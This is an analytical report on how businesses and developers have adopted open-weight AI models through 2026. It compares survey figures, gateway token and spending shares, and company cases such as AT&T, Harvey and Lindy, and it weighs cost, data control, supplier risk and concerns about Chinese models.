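Companies give the risk that a closed model will change or disappear as one reason for moving to open-weight models. It is hard to establish how many have moved, because the available figures count different things. A survey counts people, while a traffic record counts the tokens or requests that pass through one company's servers. A company report covers a single customer, usually in the words of an executive who chose the system.

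### What developers say they use

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in finished products that people rely on, compared with 63% for closed models. The margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 4 points. More developers used open models, but multiplying each rate by the share of developers who used that kind of model still puts closed models ahead, with 45% of all respondents running a closed model in production and 40% an open one.

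Mozilla also asked what makes open models difficult to use. The table gives some of the answers.

| Difficulty | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
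| No major difficulty | 12% |

The most commonly named obstacles are too close together to rank with confidence. Mozilla states that respondents in every region named the same obstacles, but the share who named security ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia. The question went to 1,411 people, of whom only about 1,180 were using open models at the time, so some must have been former users. Former users named operational problems more often than other respondents did, but were no more likely to name cost or compliance.

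Only 17% complained about performance, but the other 83% did not necessarily find open models as good as closed ones. Developers choose which tasks to give each model, and half of these developers could use a closed model for the hard ones.

Most of the operational difficulties come from self-hosting. A developer who rents an open model through an API leaves deployment and scaling to the provider, much as with a closed model. The production gap may therefore depend more on whether developers self-host or rent than on whether the weights are public.

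SlashData and Mozilla attribute the lower production rate of open models in large companies to missing tools, not a lack of money. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in companies with more than 1,000 employees, but the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. If money were the problem, they argue, large companies would have solved it. But large companies also have stricter legal and security reviews, and closed suppliers can often provide the paperwork these require. This difference would produce the same pattern even if the tools for open models were excellent.

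Mozilla has an interest in the result, since it announced the report with the slogan "Be owners, not renters" and called for investment in the tools and infrastructure around open models. The 79% figure supports Mozilla's case, which is a reason for some caution. The production gap reflects less well on open models, which makes it more believable, though it also supports the call for investment.

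The survey counts each developer once, so a student who uses a model for a weekend project counts as much as a developer who uses one to run a bank's customer service. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, an earlier survey, counted organisations and found that 63% used an open-source AI model. Neither figure measures how much work the models are used for.

### Traffic through OpenRouter and Vercel

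Companies that pass requests on to many models can measure usage directly. Two of them, OpenRouter and the web-hosting company Vercel, publish figures. Vercel's service is called AI Gateway.

According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026), a *New York Times* article, puts the open-weight share among US users of OpenRouter at 58% in August, up from 10% a year earlier.

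The open-weight share of tokens rose just as fast on Vercel, from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin. The table's figures for some of the months between come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August spending figure comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

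| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vercel sometimes revises earlier months, and Kitson gives 13% for April. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that the share of tokens had passed 70% by October.

Open models can gain share without closed models losing work. Vercel's total volume grew by 59% in July. Given the shares in the table, open models processed about twice as many tokens as in June, and closed models about 43% more. Most of the new tokens came from additional work.

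#### Who uses a gateway

Gateways attract customers who want to change models. A company that has settled on one closed model can buy it directly from the developer and has little reason to pay an intermediary. On Vercel's gateway, a customer can change models by editing one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks.

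These customers will adopt a cheap new model sooner than most companies, and they may drop it sooner too. The figures therefore show changes in the market early but overstate their extent.

Direct sales are also much larger. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenRouter, reported in late 2025 that OpenRouter was processing more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. If half of OpenRouter's tokens went to open models, adding OpenAI's API, which sells closed models, would lower the open share of the combined total to about 5%. Both companies have grown since, but the example shows that a 50% open share on a gateway may be a poor guide to the open share of the whole market.

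Gateway records also miss some use of open models. Tokens that a company generates on its own servers never reach OpenRouter or Vercel, so the gateways' records can't measure self-hosting. Vercel's open-weight share counts only models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, leaving out those from Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and other developers.

#### Tokens, requests and spending

The same customer can appear to use mainly open or mainly closed models, depending on whether one counts requests, tokens or spending. Suppose a company sends an open model 900 short messages to sort, each 1,000 tokens long, and sends a closed model 100 programming tasks of 50,000 tokens each. The open model costs $0.30 per million tokens and the closed one $5. The open model then receives 90% of the requests, but only about 15% of the tokens and 1% of the spending.

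| Measure | Open model | Closed model | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Tokens | 0.9 million | 5 million | 15% |
| Spending | $0.27 | $25 | 1% |

A share of requests counts every message equally, however trivial. A share of tokens favours models that do long tasks or use more tokens than they need. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request on Vercel as K2.5, so its launch raised the open share of tokens much more than the open share of requests. A share of spending gives more weight to work that customers are willing to pay a lot for, but the open share falls when an open provider cuts its prices, even if customers use the model more.

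On Vercel, open models have a large share of tokens and a small share of spending. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates from the August figures that tokens from closed models cost 7.8 times as much on average as tokens from open ones. Anthropic accounted for 64% of spending that month. In programming, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic accounted for more than 80% of spending. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so the figures exclude any discounts that large customers negotiate.

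Until June, nearly all the growth in open models came from low-priced ones. In July, however, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 won a meaningful amount of spending at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, which suggests that at least some customers were choosing open models for more than a low price. Vercel attributes over 90% of July's growth in open-weight spending to the two models' developers.

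Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, although such models processed 29% of all the gateway's tokens that month. A fairly small number of heavy users probably accounted for much of the traffic.

### Large companies in August 2026

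In the month that open models passed half of Vercel's tokens, Kulp (2026) reported in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that they were "far from the norm" in large organisations, apart from a few niches. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the accounting firm PwC, told Kulp that clients constantly asked about open models but that he didn't yet see them used at scale. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, called the growth in business spending on open models "marginal but meaningful". Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate what American businesses buy.

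According to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, the research firm Gartner estimated that fewer than 10% of business use cases ran on open models and expected more than 50% to do so within two years. Forecasts like this deserve little weight, but the current figure is compatible with Vercel's. A company with twenty uses for AI might move only one to an open model, but if that one is summarising every customer call, it could account for most of the company's tokens.

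The research platform AlphaSense counted about six times as many mentions of open models in earnings calls and investor meetings in August and September as a year earlier. Companies that mentioned them included the bank PNC and the manufacturer Siemens. A mention doesn't show that a company uses the models for anything important.

### AT&T

The US telecommunications company AT&T is the most cited example of a large company that has moved work to open models. The figures usually quoted come from the *Financial Times*, which reported in late September that AT&T processed about 45 billion tokens a day, ran about 40% of its AI workload on open models and planned to reach 70% within a year. A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), names Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, as the source. Markus gave other journalists somewhat different numbers.

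| Report | Share on open models | Expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 12 August | About 25% | 70 to 80% over time |
| Tan, September | 40%, up from 20% in May | Perhaps 60% in the coming months |
| *Financial Times*, late September | About 40% | 70% within a year |

Use may really have risen from 25% to 40% in under a month, or Markus may have counted it differently. Some reports describe the figure as a share of "AI use" and others as a share of "workload". The percentage could vary greatly depending on whether it measures tokens, requests or tasks.

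AT&T runs some open models in its own data centres, which Markus says reduces costs further, and expects to keep using cloud services. Its router picks the cheapest suitable model for each request. Open models do all the summarising and analysis of customer-service calls. AT&T has also trained an open model called OTel on telecommunications data. OTel supports agents that look for the causes of network faults.

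At 45 billion tokens a day, saving 10 cents per million tokens comes to $1.6 million a year. AT&T also has enough steady work to keep its own servers busy, unlike most self-hosters.

The claimed savings are harder to interpret. In an article about AT&T's move to open models, Tan reports that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. But in July, AMD, AT&T and Microsoft had already announced a saving of up to 80%, which they credited to a gateway that reuses stored results, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *AAI 2026：Open Telco AI最佳化模型、基礎設施與Token成本* (2026). Markus also told Dow Jones that switching to open models saved 80 to 90% in certain applications.

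Moving 40% of the work to open models could by itself cut the total bill by 80% only if that work had accounted for at least 80% of the cost. If all the work cost about the same per unit, an 80% saving on the part that moved would reduce the total by only 32%. The higher figures probably refer to the largest savings on particular tasks, and the stored results probably account for part of those savings.

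PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that AT&T cut the cost of programming and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56% by routing requests to cheaper models. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Mark Austin of AT&T said that quality fell by just 2%. If quality means the share of tasks done correctly, the cost of each correct result fell by about 55%, before counting the time people spent finding the extra mistakes. A router can also choose a cheap closed model, so the saving can't be attributed to open-weight models alone.

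AT&T has measured its token volume, its bills and its use of open models, but outsiders have only its summaries. Markus's claim that fine-tuned open models match or beat closed ones on certain tasks may well be true, and it fits the experiments with small specialised models, but it comes from the person responsible for the system.

### Tinder, CUNY and Harvey

The *Financial Times* article also covers the dating app Tinder. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said that AI spending rose from an annual rate of about $1 million in January to $10 million by July. Tinder then began sending some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models. Kuruvila also said that the leading closed models were already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, and that there would be no reason to pay for them if open models caught up.

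Tinder's bill rose tenfold before the change to open models, which is good evidence of why Tinder wanted the change. The figure doesn't show how much the open models saved, how well they worked, or whether Tinder hosts them itself or rents them.

The CUNY AI Lab has documented how it gets access to models much better. It rents open models through Amazon Bedrock, Cloudflare and OpenRouter on a fixed budget, and can switch providers without changing the models it offers users. One application, Studios, was still running on Claude in July while the lab finished its procurement process.

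The CUNY AI Lab supports its choice with list prices and public benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, the best open model in its comparison scored 91.2 and the best closed model scored 94.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the scores were 62.1 and 69.2. The lab writes that open models have nearly closed the gap in capability, but acknowledges that no benchmark shows whether they are as useful across a university's work. Prices and benchmarks can justify a trial, but the lab would need results from its own users to show that students got equally good help.

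Kulp reports that open models are more popular in highly regulated industries, and Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI names finance and healthcare as examples, because organisations there often need to keep data on local machines. Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, which have strict duties of confidentiality. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these costs pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June. The margin became positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3.

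Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of a service. At 50%, Harvey spent 50 cents to earn each dollar, and at minus 50% it spent $1.50. Once the margin turned positive, it was spending less than a dollar, so its costs had fallen by at least a third relative to revenue. Higher prices or better caching could have contributed to that drop. The margin measures only the company's finances. A law firm would need to know how often the new model makes legal mistakes, and a hospital could learn little from this case about how an open model would handle patients' records.

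### Cost and speed

Cost is the reason these companies give most often, and the best supported. Lindy, which sells AI assistants, is the clearest example of a full switch. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which its chief executive, Flo Crivello, described as ten times cheaper than what the company used before.

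Lindy evaluated open models for six to nine months, and Crivello told Digital Today that the move required "100 times more work than expected", mostly in testing the model on real tasks and rewriting prompts. He also said that performance improved in Lindy's main uses, and that the company might return if Anthropic cut its prices dramatically.

Lindy's saving may have shrunk when DeepSeek raised its prices in August, a month after that report. If Lindy's whole bill had risen by the same factor as the peak output price of V4 Pro, a tenfold advantage would have fallen to about twofold. Lindy could have looked for a cheaper provider of the same weights.

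MIT Sloan describes an earlier study, co-authored by the economist Frank Nagle, which found that closed models had about 80% of usage although they cost six times as much on average. Price therefore can't be the only consideration. Open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance at release, and the study estimates that moving work to them wherever it made sense could save about $25 billion a year. The actual savings may be smaller, since the remaining 10% of performance can matter a great deal on difficult tasks and switching also costs money.

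Developers in the Mozilla survey also named infrastructure costs as an obstacle to open models, although Mozilla lists cost among their main reasons for choosing a model. The two answers are consistent if developers find open models cheap to rent but GPUs expensive.

Customers seem to care more about cost as their products mature. Fitz Nowlan, who leads AI at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that the company had spent a year and a half exploring what AI could do, with little concern for cost. Once it had found uses worth keeping, it began testing whether open models could do the same work for less.

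Nowlan also mentions lower latency, but there is less evidence that speed is a general advantage. Speed depends heavily on the provider and its hardware, as the endpoints for gpt-oss-120b showed. However, a self-hoster can place a small model close to its users.

### Data control and fine-tuning

Digital Realty, a data centre operator, uses open-weight models to control its data. It built an internal chat system that runs on open-weight models and chooses between open and closed models based on how sensitive a task is. Some internal data goes only to models on private infrastructure. Scott Wallace, a director at the company, said that customer data does not go to outside frontier models.

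This is a reason to self-host open models rather than rent them. CUNY rents its open models, so it has to rely on its contracts, as a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic does.

Both companies say they don't train on their business customers' data, but some customers still worry. Markus calls AT&T's data "the gold mine", and Nowlan mentions the risk that an AI developer might launch a product that competes with its customer's. Self-hosting reduces these risks by keeping the data away from the developer, but the customer's own staff then have to secure the servers.

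Fine-tuning gives companies another reason to prefer open weights. AT&T and Harvey both adapted an open model to their own field. According to a joint announcement with AMD and Microsoft, AT&T processed 1 trillion tokens of text, selected the most useful 400 billion and used them to train OTel 2.0 further. Few organisations have that much specialised text or the staff to prepare it, and 18% of respondents to the Mozilla survey named fine-tuning as a difficulty. Companies with a narrow, repetitive task can get useful results with much less text.

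### When a supplier withdraws or restricts a model

A customer of a closed model can also lose access to it at short notice. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became unavailable on Vercel's gateway for three weeks because of US export controls. Access resumed on 1 July, and daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had not used it before. Many earlier customers had presumably switched to other models and stayed with them.

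Location can also limit access. Fortune, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that JPMorgan removed Claude from the tools available to its Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's licence. Goldman Sachs had made a similar decision earlier. Some employees at both banks lost access to a model that was still running.

A change of terms can have the same effect. The Next Web reports that Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, ran 1,000 agents on an Anthropic model through subscriptions costing $200 per employee. Anthropic then stopped allowing outside systems to use subscriptions. Telnyx's chief executive, David Casem, said paying by use would have cost about $100,000 a day, so the company rebuilt its system around Z.ai's models.

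Telnyx had been getting unusually cheap access, which Anthropic had an obvious reason to end. A company already paying by the token would not have faced the same increase. Still, the case shows why a business might not want its costs to depend on one supplier's rules.

Self-hosting protects a company from all three problems if the licence permits the company's use, while renting open weights protects it only partly. Customers still depend on other intermediaries. In August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, and in September Nvidia bought Hugging Face, from which most people download open models.

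### What closed services include

Closed services come with security and privacy assurances that a self-hoster has to arrange separately. Mozilla lists three that these services include by default: SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects data; terms that meet HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information; and zero data retention, under which the supplier doesn't store customers' requests. A hospital that runs its own model keeps its records on its own machines but has to secure and document those machines itself.

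Buyers may also want support when the system fails. More than a fifth of respondents to the Mozilla survey named a lack of specialised support as a problem with open models. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that a business has to decide early which model to use, how to host it and where to begin. Kulp adds that businesses should check the source of the files for malware and test the model thoroughly.

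These advantages come partly from the large company selling the service, whichever model it runs. A business that uses an open-weight model through a major cloud provider can also get support and security documents, as CUNY could through Amazon Bedrock. For a small company with confidential data and no security staff, a well-documented service may be the safer choice.

### Concerns about Chinese models

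Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and some US companies won't use them. Their concerns have different remedies.

Customers who rent a model from a Chinese company may worry that their data will reach China. A business that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, or rents them from a US provider, doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. But self-hosting can't remove a bias the developer trained into the model. Nowlan thinks political bias matters little for SmartBear's tests, which involve choosing tools and moving work between systems. It would matter more for a model that answers questions about history or current affairs. A hidden flaw in a model's behaviour would be harder to find and remain in every copy of the weights.

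Regulation is another risk. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against one. A later ban couldn't remove files that companies had already downloaded, but it could make it illegal to use them in a product. Suppliers also have to consider their customers' views. Kaur said that the Chinese models "tend to perform better" but was unsure whether Tanium should offer them to its customers.

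AT&T studies Chinese models but does not use them. It told the *New York Times* that it uses US models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Its large share of open models is therefore not evidence that it has moved to Chinese ones, although the headline of 机器之心's article about AT&T and Tinder calls China the biggest winner. A company that excludes Chinese models gives up some performance, since the best US open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in early December.

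### Using both

Tan reports that most US businesses combine open and closed models, as half the developers in the Mozilla survey do. Jerry Tang, chief executive of Atlas Cloud, told Tan that closed models are still better at demanding work such as programming, while open ones often excel at simple, specialised tasks. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that using the best models for everything is wasteful. Both executives have a commercial interest in this argument, but what customers do on Vercel is consistent with it.

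Some systems divide a single job between models. At Telnyx, Anthropic's Fable plans the work and Z.ai's models do most of it. The programming company Cursor tested a similar arrangement by having AI build a web browser from scratch. Doing the whole job with GPT-5.5 cost a little over $10,000, while splitting it between Cursor's own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. This was one project, and Cursor sells access to Composer. The saving didn't require customers to download any weights.

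Closed developers can keep customers the same way, by offering cheaper models of their own. In August, nine in ten teams that had used Claude Fable 5 on Vercel reduced their use of it. More of them switched to Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. AT&T also expects to keep using closed models. According to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, it plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat over the coming years and to use open models for more of the growth.
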